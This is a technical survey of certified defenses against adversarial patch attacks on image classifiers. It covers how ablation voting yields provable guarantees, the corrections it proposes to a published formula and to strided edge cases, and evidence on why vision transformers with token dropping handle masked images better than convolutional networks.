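# Vision transformers and token dropping in certified defenses against adversarial patches

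## Patch attacks, masked copies of an image, and vision transformers

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image in which an attacker can set every pixel to make a classifier return the wrong label. The attack also works in the physical world, where someone can print the patch as a sticker and put it on a road sign so that it appears in photographs of the sign. A certified defense is a classifier with a mathematical proof, for particular images, that no patch up to a given size can change the label it returns.

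One family of certified defenses makes many copies of an image, masks almost everything in each copy, classifies all the copies and takes a vote. These defenses typically used convolutional networks as classifiers, and they were slow and inaccurate. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the convolutional networks with vision transformers, a newer kind of network that cuts an image into tiles, and skipped the computation on tiles that the mask hides completely. Accuracy and speed both rose sharply. Vision transformers have since become a standard choice. *MRCert* (2026) uses one as its base model because many certified patch defenses get their best results with vision transformers.

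### What the attacker may do

Most research on certified patch defenses uses the same threat model, that is, the same list of what the attacker can do. The attacker gets one square of limited size, fills it with any pixel values, and places it anywhere, including on top of the object to be recognized. The attacker also knows the network's weights and every detail of the defense. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give the formal version. Starting from an image x, the attacker can produce any image of the form

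(1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z

where p is a mask equal to 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and z is any image whatsoever. The defender knows only an upper bound on the size of the square.

The restriction to square patches is less limiting than it seems. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) points out that a guarantee against a square also holds against any shape that fits inside it, because an attacker who controls the square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. The restriction to a single patch of known maximum size matters more. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about size and placement often fail in practice, for instance in medical images, where artifacts can be irregular, overlapping or spread over several regions. The guarantees also don't cover attacks that change every pixel of an image slightly.

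The standard test bed is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most networks take these images at 224×224 pixels. Papers most often report results for patches of 32×32 pixels, which cover about 2% of the image. Patches of 23×23 and 39×39 pixels cover about 1% and 3%. Some of the early work used images of 299×299 pixels, where a 2% patch measures 42×42.

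Patches of this size can defeat an ordinary classifier. Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with patches covering 3% of the pixels. They tried only five random positions per image and kept the most effective attack. The network misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images.

### Why defenses came with proofs

The first defenses tried to find the patch and neutralize it. Digital Watermarking masked dense regions where small pixel changes would strongly affect the classifier's error. Local Gradient Smoothing damped regions where neighboring pixels differed sharply, as they do inside a typical patch. Both worked well against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

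Chiang and colleagues then tested both defenses against an attacker who takes the defense into account. An attacker usually makes a patch by computing how each pixel affects the classifier's error and adjusting the pixels step by step to increase that error. Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step of Local Gradient Smoothing in this computation. Digital Watermarking's masking step has no usable derivative, so they treated it as if it left the image unchanged when working backwards through the network. Against 42×42 patches, accuracy fell from 78% to 14% under Local Gradient Smoothing and from 56% to 13% under Digital Watermarking. Against 60×60 patches, accuracy was 3% and 5%, respectively. The attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image, which makes it much weaker than the threat model allows.

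Testing a defense against a particular attack gives only an upper bound on its accuracy, because a better attack could lower it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defense, still substantially bypass existing empirical defenses for systems that locate objects in images. Some defenses held up fairly well, particularly those that use complex or randomized models, but this doesn't prove that they would withstand other attacks.

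A certificate gives a lower bound instead. Chiang and colleagues used interval arithmetic to build the first one for patches. For a fixed patch position, they let each pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and kept the other pixels fixed. They then computed bounds on each number inside the network, layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case within these bounds, no patch at that position can succeed.

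But the calculation has to cover every possible patch position. An n×n patch has (m − n + 1)² possible positions in an m×m image. That is 784 for a 5×5 patch on the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10, a small ten-class data set, and 37,249 for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. The intervals are also loose, so the network needs special training to get useful certificates. Chiang and colleagues judged the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet".

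### Masked copies and a vote

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead builds its defense on ablations, without changing the inside of the network. An ablation is a copy of the image in which everything is masked except a small region. A column ablation keeps a vertical strip at full height, and a block ablation keeps a square. The strip can start at any pixel column and wraps around at the edge, so a 224 × 224 image has 224 column ablations. It has 224 × 224 = 50,176 block ablations, which is one reason work on ImageNet has mostly used columns.

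An ordinary network, called the base classifier, labels each ablation separately. The whole procedure, which returns the most common label, is called the smoothed classifier. A patch can change the labels of only those ablations whose retained strip it touches, so a large enough lead for the winning label proves that no patch of the given size can overturn it.

The name "derandomized smoothing" refers to removing the random sampling used in earlier smoothing defenses. Those defenses classified a random sample of altered images and estimated the outcome of the vote, so their guarantees held only with high probability. Levine and Feizi's previous method kept individual pixels chosen at random. On a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, it might keep 45 pixels, which can be chosen in about 4 × 10⁷³ ways. There are few enough contiguous strips to classify every one, so the vote count is exact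 and the guarantee is unconditional within the threat model. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still generates its masked copies by column ablation, at 224×224 pixels and with a vision transformer as the base classifier.

Two numbers describe how good such a defense is:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Some papers call it standard accuracy.
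- Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the vote also proves that no patch of the stated size can change the label.

Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it is meaningful only for a stated patch size. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 30% against 32×32 patches, no attack using one such patch, including attacks not yet invented, can push its accuracy on those test images below 30%. The true accuracy under attack may well be higher, because some images without a certificate may still resist every such attack.

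The proof establishes only that the smoothed classifier's prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also be provably stable. An image with such a prediction counts towards neither clean nor certified accuracy. Computing certified accuracy therefore requires the true labels. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that deployed classifiers with certified defenses of this kind predict without true labels, and that certified accuracy on a labeled test set serves as an estimate of their robustness in use.

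### Two ways to process an image

This scheme depends on a base classifier that can recognize an object from a narrow strip of the image. The two main types of image network do this very differently.

A convolutional network processes an image with local filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3×3. It slides each filter across the image, multiplying the weights by the pixels underneath and adding up the results at each position. This produces a new grid of numbers, to which the next layer applies its own filters. With 3×3 filters, each number after the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels, and each number after the second depends on 5×5. The region of the image that can influence a number is called its receptive field, and it grows with depth. A network such as ResNet-50 averages its final features over all positions and computes a score for each class from the average.

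The receptive field at the last layer of ResNet-50 measures 483×483 pixels, larger than a whole 224×224 image, although the pixels near its center have far more influence than those at the edge. This partly explains why patches are so effective. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Xiang and colleagues, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong predictions at individual positions of the final grid from 59.9% to 84.4%. The patch also produced abnormally large values, a few of which can dominate an average.

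*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model processes a 224×224 image as follows.

1. The network cuts the image into square tiles of 16×16 pixels. There are 14 rows of 14 tiles, so 196 in total.
2. It lists the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values of each tile and multiplies them by a learned matrix. The result is a vector called a token. In ViT-Base, a mid-sized version that recurs throughout this literature, the token also has 768 entries.
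3. It adds to each token a learned vector for the tile's position. Without this the network could not tell a tile in the top left corner from the same tile at the bottom right.
4. It puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the list. This one belongs to no tile and serves to collect information about the image as a whole.
5. The 197 vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base. A final linear step turns the class token into a score for each class.

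The important operation in each layer is self-attention. The layer multiplies each token by learned matrices to produce three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all 197 tokens and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses those weights to average the values and adds the result to the token. Several such comparisons run in parallel, and then a small network processes each token separately.

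In a vision transformer, a tile at the left edge of the image can influence a tile at the right edge in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them. The attention weights depend on the image's content, so different images produce different patterns of influence. This is the main reason to expect transformers to cope better with an image that is mostly masked.

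Dosovitskiy and colleagues observe that every layer of a convolutional network has locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image built in, while a transformer must learn almost all spatial relations from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They matched or outperformed the ResNets after pre-training on larger datasets of 14 million to 300 million images. A transformer can also process any number of tokens that fits in memory, whereas a convolutional network needs a complete grid.

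### The starting point in 2020

Levine and Feizi had only convolutional networks to work with. For ImageNet they used a ResNet-50 with six input channels instead of three, so that masked pixels could be encoded differently from every real color. They trained it for 60 epochs on column ablations 25 pixels wide. The base classifier voted for every class whose score passed a threshold and abstained if none did. On 1,000 test images of 299×299 pixels, the smoothed classifier reached 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against 42×42 patches.

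Later papers usually quote slightly different figures, which come from *PatchGuard*. Xiang and colleagues ran the models that Levine and Feizi released and measured 44.4% clean accuracy, with certified accuracies of 17.7%, 14.0% and 11.2% against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. These measurements also used 299×299 images, which require 299 classifications each, compared with 224 for the now usual 224×224 images.

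This was an advance for its time. Levine and Feizi guaranteed 13.9% accuracy against every possible 42×42 patch, about the same as the 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing had kept against one particular attack. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, their certified accuracy of 57.6% was nearly double the 30.3% achieved with interval arithmetic.

The defense had two serious problems for practical use, the first of which was low accuracy. An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly, so the defense lost more than 30 percentage points on unattacked images. It could certify only about one image in seven against a 2% patch. Part of the shortfall came from the training, since Salman and colleagues later got better results from the same kind of network by stopping before it overfitted, but a large gap remained.

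The second problem was speed. Salman and colleagues found that a smoothed ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds to process a batch of 1,024 images, while an undefended one took 0.67 seconds. The smoothed network took about 223 times as long, which is almost exactly what one would expect from classifying each image 224 times. In the *PATCHCURE* experiments, which used different hardware, Xiang and colleagues measured 1.5 images per second for Levine and Feizi's defense and 295.5 for an undefended ResNet-50. A larger base classifier is the obvious remedy for low accuracy, but it makes the defense even slower because the larger network has to run once for every ablation.

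## How a vote over ablations becomes a guarantee

Let n_c(x) be the number of ablations of an image x that the base classifier labels as class c. With 224 column ablations and one vote each, these counts add up to 224, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest count. Whether this prediction is certified depends on how the winning class's lead compares with the number of votes one patch could change.

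Let Δ be the largest number of ablations whose retained strip a single patch can touch. If the patch misses a strip, it lies entirely in the masked area of that ablation. The ablation is then identical before and after the attack, and so is its vote. If the patch touches the strip, the attacker may be able to turn the vote into anything. The worst outcome is that the winner loses one vote and its strongest rival gains one, which shrinks the lead by two. Across all touched ablations the lead shrinks by at most 2Δ, so no patch can change the label if

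n_c(x) > max n_c′(x) + 2Δ

where c is the winning class and the maximum runs over all other classes c′. Salman and colleagues use the condition in this form, and took the guarantee over unchanged from Levine and Feizi.

### Counting the ablations a patch can touch

Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and occupies pixel columns i to i + m − 1. A strip of width b that starts at column j occupies columns j to j + b − 1. The two share a column exactly when j is at least i − b + 1 and at most i + m − 1. That range contains m + b − 1 whole numbers, and a strip starts at every column, so

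Δ = m + b − 1

Near the left edge of the image, some of these starting positions wrap around to the right edge, but the count stays the same because the starts are evenly spaced all the way around.

Most of the ImageNet experiments by Salman and colleagues use strips 19 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most Δ = 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of these strips, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 2Δ = 100 votes out of 224. If an image gets 150 votes for "goldfinch", 40 for "canary" and 34 scattered over other classes, the lead is 110 and the prediction is certified. Even if the attacker turned 50 goldfinch votes into canary votes, goldfinch would still win by 100 to 90. For a 39-pixel patch, Δ is 57 and the lead must exceed 114. The same prediction is then not certified, because turning 57 goldfinch votes into canary votes would make canary win by 97 to 93.

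A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. To win 97 to 93, the attacker would need a patch position where all 57 touched ablations currently vote for goldfinch, and a single pattern of pixels that changes all of those votes to canary.

The votes don't depend on the patch size, so a defender can count them once and work out the largest patch that cannot overturn the lead, which is 36 pixels in this example. PatchGuard, by contrast, sets its masks for one patch size in advance. Salman and colleagues list 26.0% certified accuracy for a PatchGuard model on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image, and 0% against patches covering 3%.

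No lead can exceed 224 votes, so with 19-pixel strips the condition cannot be met for any patch of 94 pixels or more, however good the base classifier is. Wider strips make the condition harder to meet at every patch size. With 37-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 68 and the lead must exceed 136, so the extra width helps only if it makes the individual votes more accurate.

### Ties, abstentions and exact counts

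Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class that comes first in the list of labels. If the winner comes before its rival in that list, it survives a tie, and a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough. Otherwise it needs one vote more. Their version of the condition is

n_c(x) ≥ max [n_c′(x) + 1(c > c′)] + 2Δ

where 1(c > c′) equals 1 if the winner comes later in the list and 0 if it comes earlier. The strict inequality of Salman and colleagues is valid under any tie rule. The price is that it rejects some images whose lead is exactly 2Δ.

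In Levine and Feizi's defense, an ablation can also vote for several classes or for none. The proof still works because each ablation adds either 0 or 1 to the count of any given class, so one patch still moves each count by at most Δ. Abstaining mattered a lot on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, because many strips are entirely black and a classifier that must pick a class votes arbitrarily on them. With the best settings for each rule, certified accuracy against 5×5 patches was 53.2% with abstentions and 22.2% without. On the color photographs of CIFAR-10, where a strip nearly always shows something, the two rules' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

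Besides removing the sampling error, exact counting lets the defender compare the winner directly with the runner-up. Randomized defenses often require the winner to keep more than half of all votes, as if every other vote had gone to a single other class. The goldfinch image would fail that test because it has 150 votes and would need more than 112 + 50 = 162. Levine and Feizi compared sampled and exact versions of column smoothing on CIFAR-10, with one vote per ablation, and found that exact counting raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

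### A tighter test for each patch position

The 2Δ condition assumes that every ablation the patch touches currently votes for the winner, which is often false. Changing an ablation that already votes for canary can't add to canary's count, and changing one that votes for a third class can't reduce goldfinch's.

Some defenses therefore test every patch position separately, counting every touched ablation as a vote for the rival. They issue a certificate if the winner's untouched votes still exceed the rival's total at every position. In the 39-pixel example, suppose that at every position at least five of the 57 touched ablations vote for something other than goldfinch. Goldfinch then keeps at least 150 − 52 = 98 votes, and canary can reach at most 40 + 57 = 97, so the image is certified after all. This takes only extra arithmetic on votes the defender has already collected.

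*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* reports 41.0% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet for this test, using a ViT-Base model and 19-pixel strips. Salman and colleagues report 38.3% with the 2Δ condition and a model of the same size. The two groups fine-tuned their models separately, so the tighter test may not account for the whole difference.

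### Skipping ablations, and two errors to avoid

To save time, a defender can use only every s-th ablation, where s is the stride. A stride of 10 leaves 23 ablations of a 224-pixel image, and accuracy often falls only slightly. The patch still touches the strips that start within a run of m + b − 1 neighboring columns, but only every s-th column now has a strip. A run of that length contains at most

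Δ = ⌈(m + b − 1)/s⌉

starting positions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

The appendix to Salman and colleagues' paper gives a different formula, ⌈(m + s − 1)/s⌉, which omits the strip width b. This must be a misprint. At a stride of 1 it gives Δ = m, while the main text gives m + b − 1. The appendix formula also contradicts the paper's results. For a given model and set of ablations, certified accuracy depends on the patch size only through Δ, so two patch sizes with the same Δ must have the same certified accuracy. The table compares the two formulas with the results for ViT-Base at b = 19 and s = 10.

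| Patch width | Δ from the printed formula | Δ with b included | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pixels (1%) | 4 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 32 pixels (2%) | 5 | 5 | 36.9% |
| 39 pixels (3%) | 5 | 6 | 31.4% |

The first and second rows match, as the formula with b predicts, whereas under the printed formula the second and third should match. All six networks in the paper show the same pattern at this setting. With 25-pixel strips and the same stride, the formula with b gives 5, 6 and 7, and the three accuracies all differ (40.9%, 35.2% and 29.8%).

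So the experiments evidently used the right dependence on b. The error may come from notation, since Levine and Feizi use s for the strip's width, and m + s − 1 is correct in their paper. It matters to anyone who implements the defense from the appendix, because for a 39-pixel patch the printed formula would accept a lead of 11 votes when at least 13 are needed, and some of the resulting certificates would be false.

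The formula with b doesn't fix the second problem, which arises when strips wrap around the edge of the image. Their starting positions then lie on a circle of 224 columns. With a stride of 10, the strips start at columns 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 220, and the next start is column 0 again, only 4 columns after 220. Strips there are closer together than the formula allows for.

A 32-pixel patch at the left edge, on columns 0 to 31, touches six strips, while the formula allows for five. Four of them start at 0, 10, 20 and 30. The other two start at 210 and 220 and wrap around to cover columns 0 to 4 and 0 to 14, respectively. Of the 193 horizontal positions the patch can take, 11 have this problem, all within 14 pixels of the left edge. The problem also occurs with a stride of 5, where a 32-pixel patch that starts at column 4 touches 11 strips instead of 10.

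Salman and colleagues define column ablations as wrapping around, but they don't explain how they handled the edge in their strided experiments, so their strided results may need correcting. If they used wrapped strips with Δ = 5, the figure of 36.9% against 32-pixel patches is too high under the 2Δ condition and should be 31.4%, the figure for Δ = 6. The result for 23-pixel patches would still hold, because such a patch never touches more than five strips, even at the edge. Results at a stride of 1 need no correction.

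The problem is easy to avoid. Strides that divide 224, such as 7, 8, 14 or 16, space the strips evenly around the circle. Strips that stop at the edge instead of wrapping never produce the tight spacing. Adding one to Δ is always enough. A defender who tests each patch position separately can also count the strips touched at each one.

### Which patches the certificate covers

A retained strip runs the full height of the image, so a patch touches it whenever the two share a pixel column, and only the patch's width matters. A certificate against 32×32 patches therefore also covers a full-height stripe 32 pixels wide, which has seven times as many pixels and fills 14% of the image. It also covers irregular shapes and multiple separate patches, as long as everything fits within one band of 32 columns.

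Vertical strips protect much less against wide, flat patches. A patch 64 pixels wide and 16 high has the same area as a 32×32 square, but with 19-pixel strips it touches up to 82 ablations and raises the required lead from more than 100 to more than 164. A thin line across the full width of the image touches every strip, and no lead is large enough. Horizontal strips would protect better against wide patches and worse against tall ones. Levine and Feizi tried them on MNIST and certified 45.3% of validation images against 5×5 patches, compared with 53.2% for vertical strips. Block ablations limit the effect of both wide and tall patches, but one patch can touch (m + b − 1)² of them.

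If the attacker has k separate patches, each can touch up to Δ ablations, and the lead must exceed 2kΔ. Two 32-pixel patches require a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. For three such patches, or two of 39 pixels, the required lead exceeds the total number of votes, so certification is impossible.

### Why any base classifier will do

The proof's sole assumption about the base classifier is that its output for an ablation depends only on the retained pixels and their position. The proof does not depend on the architecture, the training or the attacker's knowledge of the weights, so Salman and colleagues could replace a convolutional network with a vision transformer without a new proof.

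A base classifier that labeled every strip "goldfish" would earn a certificate for every image but classify only about 0.1% of them correctly. A better base classifier raises certified accuracy by making more of the votes correct.

But the assumption is easy to violate by accident. If a program adjusts the brightness of the whole image before masking, the patch can influence every strip through the average brightness. The same happens if a network normalizes each ablation with statistics from the other ablations in its batch. In a vision transformer, masking tokens after a layer of self-attention over the full image is too late, because every token may already depend on every tile. Removing the tokens of fully masked tiles before the first attention layer is safe, because the choice of tokens depends only on where the strip is.

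Levine and Feizi also attacked their own defense, which is a useful check on the implementation because accuracy under attack must not fall below the certified bound. They attacked a version that averages the base classifier's scores, since the votes are whole numbers and have no usable derivative. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start, accuracy stayed above the bound.

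### Checking an image that may already contain a patch

Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images, but a deployed classifier receives images that someone may already have attacked. Its operator can apply the same margin condition, unchanged, to check whether to trust the label on a particular image.

Suppose the classifier receives an image y, which is either a clean image x or x with one patch added. Either way, x and y differ only inside one patch-sized region. If y passes the margin test, every image that differs from y only inside one such region gets the same label as y. That includes x, so the label of y is the one the smoothed classifier would give the clean image. *MRCert* credits this argument to Yatsura and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023 in work on image segmentation.

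An attacker can't forge such a certificate for a label that differs from the clean prediction, but may be able to prevent one. A patch can shrink the lead by up to 2Δ, so an attacked image may keep its correct label and still fail the test. The clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ to guarantee that every attacked copy passes. This is the same requirement as for two patches, and in the running example it means a lead of more than 200 votes out of 224. *MRCert* calls clean images that meet this guarantee "round-trip certified".

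Double-masking defenses can't offer this check in their standard form. They hide a small part of the image and keep the rest, the reverse of an ablation. PatchCleanser, from 2022, uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. A clean image gets a certificate if the network returns the same label under every pair of masks.

Suppose that x has such a certificate and that a patch has changed the network's label for the attacked copy y. One of the masks covers the patch. Under this mask, y and x are identical, so the network returns the label of x. This differs from the label it gives y without a mask, so y fails the test, which requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image. The defense needs this same disagreement to notice and undo the attack. *MRCert* proves that no successfully attacked copy of a certified image can get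 a certificate of its own. A vote can still certify an attacked copy when some labels disagree, because it requires only a large lead.

MRCert is also the name of a new masking defense, which uses more masks to get around the obstacle. If all two-mask copies agree with the unmasked image, the defense returns that label. Otherwise it looks for one mask after which any two further masks leave the label unchanged, and returns the label under that mask. The certificates require one more mask in each case, because a certificate for an attacked image has to hold for all its neighbors, and some of those differ from the clean original by two patches.

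*MRCert* compares this defense on ImageNet with PatchCURE, which builds on double masking, and with a voting defense called VOT. All three use the same vision transformer.

| Defense | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| *MRCert* | 16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
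| VOT | 32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| *MRCert* | 32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Against 32-pixel patches, the new defense does only slightly better than voting in the last column and certifies slightly fewer clean images. Its clear advantage is clean accuracy, which is about ten percentage points higher.

The paper also tested the two masking defenses on 500 attacked ImageNet images. With 16-pixel patches, the undefended network classified only 14.6% of the patched images correctly. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that network misclassified, and for 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE returned no correct labels with a certificate at either patch size, as the proof implies. It recovered more correct labels overall (62.2% against 49.0% for the larger patches), but the operator had no way to tell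 which ones to trust. VOT wasn't part of this test, so the comparison between voting and masking on received images is based on the guarantees in the table.

The guarantee assumes that the received image contains at most one patch of the stated size. Even then, if the classifier would mislabel the clean image, the attacked copy can have a valid certificate for the same wrong label.

### Keeping the right label among the top k

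Some applications show several answers. A shopping app may list five candidates for a product in a photograph, and the list is useful if it includes the right one. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents CostCert, which uses the votes to prove that the true label stays within the top k.

Earlier methods extended the test for each patch position by counting the rival labels that could catch up with the true label if each received all the votes of the touched ablations. They issued a certificate if there were fewer than k such rivals. This test counts the same votes many times. If a patch touches 50 ablations, the attacker controls 50 votes in total, but the test gives 50 to each of the 999 rivals on ImageNet.

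CostCert works out how many votes the attacker would really need. For each patch position it takes the following steps.

1. Remove the votes of all touched ablations, whatever they were.
2. Count how many rivals already have at least as many remaining votes as the true label, and subtract this number from k. The result is how many more rivals the attacker must lift.
3. Choose the rivals that are closest behind the true label, and add up the votes they need to draw level.

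If this total exceeds Δ at every position, the true label can't leave the top k.

The paper illustrates the difference with 17 ablations, of which 9 vote for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. A patch can touch three of them. If all three are panda votes, panda keeps 6. Dog and cat could each reach 7 with three extra votes, so under the earlier test panda might fall to third place. But the attacker would need four votes to bring both dog and cat level with panda, two for each, and has only three, so panda stays in the top two.

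For k = 1, CostCert is the same as the tighter test described above, so its certified accuracy on ImageNet against 32-pixel patches is also 41.0%. For k = 5, it certifies 66.4% of images, compared with 52.1% for the earlier test on the same votes. PatchGuard's masking strategy raises the earlier test's figure to 62.2% but somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

The gap widens for large patches. A 96-pixel patch can touch 114 of the 224 ablations, which leaves at most 110 votes out of the attacker's reach. The earlier test counts at least 114 votes for every rival, so it can't certify any image, even for the top 10. CostCert can still certify some images. If all 110 remaining votes go to the true label, the attacker needs 220 votes to push it out of the top two but controls only 114. Across three data sets, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against patches of this size for k =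 5 and k = 10.

The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because the attacker may still decide which label comes first. It also depends on each ablation casting exactly one vote. Levine and Feizi's rule lets an ablation vote for several classes, so under that rule one ablation touched by the patch could give votes to several rival classes at once, and Δ would no longer limit the total votes the attacker can add.

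## Why transformers read masked images better than convolutional networks

Salman and colleagues chose vision transformers for two reasons, which they present as intuition. Attention can concentrate on the visible strip from the first layer, and a transformer can drop the masked pixels, whereas a convolutional network has to process them. Their main experiments compare whole networks, so they show that transformers do better but not which of these reasons is right. Other studies, most of them about occluded images in general, help to separate the two.

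### What masked pixels do inside each network

A column ablation 19 pixels wide leaves a strip of the image visible and blacks out the rest. Deep inside the black area, the filters of a convolutional network return the same numbers for every image. At the borders of the strip, the jump from picture to black resembles a strong vertical contour. The next layer combines this false contour with the features next to it, so its influence spreads into the strip from both sides. No pixel in the strip is more than 10 pixels from a masked one, so after a few layers every feature of the strip depends partly on the mask.

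The final averaging step then dilutes what is left. ResNet-50 ends with a 7×7 grid of features, each centered on a 32×32 area of the image. The strip falls within one or two of the seven grid columns, and the other five or six enter the average with the same weight. This is a problem when the network wasn't trained on such images or when the contribution of the black positions varies. If that contribution were constant, the network could learn to cancel it out.

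A transformer starts from the same black pixels but can give them less weight. A 19-pixel strip usually touches two of the 14 columns of tiles, so 28 tiles show part of the image and 168 are blank. The attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the comparison scores. If all tiles had equal scores, the blank ones would get 86% of the weight. If the visible tiles score 4 points higher, they get 90%. The network has to learn to produce this difference, but it can then apply it wherever the strip is. A convolutional filter can't adjust its weights this way.

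Token dropping gives the blank tiles a weight of exactly zero without any learning. The remaining tokens keep their positions, whereas a convolutional network can't leave holes in its grid. Token dropping still leaves some masked pixels in place. The two remaining columns of tiles are 32 pixels wide in total, of which 19 are visible, so about 41% of the pixels in the remaining tokens are black.

### Early tests with blacked-out tiles

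In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) set the pixels of randomly chosen tiles to zero in all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and classified the results with pre-trained networks. With half of the tiles blacked out, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, compared with 70% for DeiT-S, a vision transformer of nearly the same size. The larger DeiT-B still classified 37% correctly with nine tenths of the tiles blacked out.

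The transformers in this test kept all 196 tokens, including the blank ones, so token dropping played no part in their results. Naseer and colleagues also mapped DeiT-B's attention and found that the early layers attend to the whole image, while the deeper ones concentrate on the visible tiles. This supports the idea that transformers give blank tokens little weight, but it happens later in the network than the intuition suggests. DeiT-B's final features also changed less than ResNet-50's. With half of the tiles blacked out, DeiT-B's class token had a correlation of 0.77 with its value for the complete image, compared with 0.13 for ResNet-50's final features.

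The size of the gap is misleading because the networks were trained differently. DeiT models learn from heavily distorted images, including some with parts replaced by gray. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) criticized earlier comparisons for such differences in training. It found that convolutional networks could match transformers against adversarial attacks when both used the same training setup. Transformers still did better on images unlike the training data, which the paper attributed mostly to their self-attention-like architecture.

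Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) disputed that conclusion in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*. They built purely convolutional networks that cut the image into tiles at the input, use larger filters and have fewer activation and normalization layers. These networks were at least as robust as transformers on unfamiliar images. So even if transformers keep an advantage when both kinds of network are trained the same way, it can come from design choices other than attention.

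### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied tools that explain a prediction by removing parts of the image and observing how the prediction changes. These tools assume that the network treats a blacked-out region as missing. If the network treats it as part of the picture instead, its prediction reflects the mask as well as the missing content. Jain and colleagues call this error missingness bias.

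They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks had trained with the same basic distortions, random cropping and horizontal flipping, which removes the main weakness of the earlier comparison. The experimenters took away 16×16 tiles one after another, in random order or starting with the most or the least important. They blacked out the tiles for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens for ViT-S. Then they measured three things:

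- **Spread of predictions.** With half of the tiles gone at random, ResNet-50's answers piled up on a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S went on spreading its answers almost evenly over the 1,000 classes.
- **Stability.** ResNet-50 quickly changed its answers even when the least important tiles went first. ViT-S kept most of its original answers after losing large parts of the image.
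- **Relevance of new answers.** When an answer changed, they used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure how close the new class was to the old one. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to the picture. Those of ViT-S stayed close.

One example is a photograph of a flatworm with some tiles blacked out. Depending on which tiles were black, ResNet-50 labeled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while ViT-S labeled it a flatworm or, at worst, a sea slug.

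The comparison so far changes both the network and the way of removing tiles. Jain and colleagues separated the two by also giving ViT-S images with blacked-out tiles and keeping all the tokens. ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The architecture therefore makes a large difference even when the blacked-out tiles stay in and training distortions are held equal.

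The bias also appeared in four other convolutional networks and with fills other than black, including the data set's average color and random colors. It was weaker when the experimenters blurred the tiles, but blurring leaves some of the content visible.

In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) isolated the effect of the fill more directly. They drew lines across the objects in 80 ImageNet photographs and made three versions of each, with the lines in black, in a color from the object or in a color from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did worst with black lines, while most of the transformers did worse with colors from the image, as humans did. All three versions hide the same pixels, so the difference must come from how each network processes the fill. Eighty images are a small sample, but the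 result agrees with that of Jain and colleagues.

Researchers have since begun to use token dropping to remove parts of an image cleanly. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop each of the 196 tokens in turn and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. If the largest drops come from tokens outside the object, the network is probably relying on the background or on something like a watermark.

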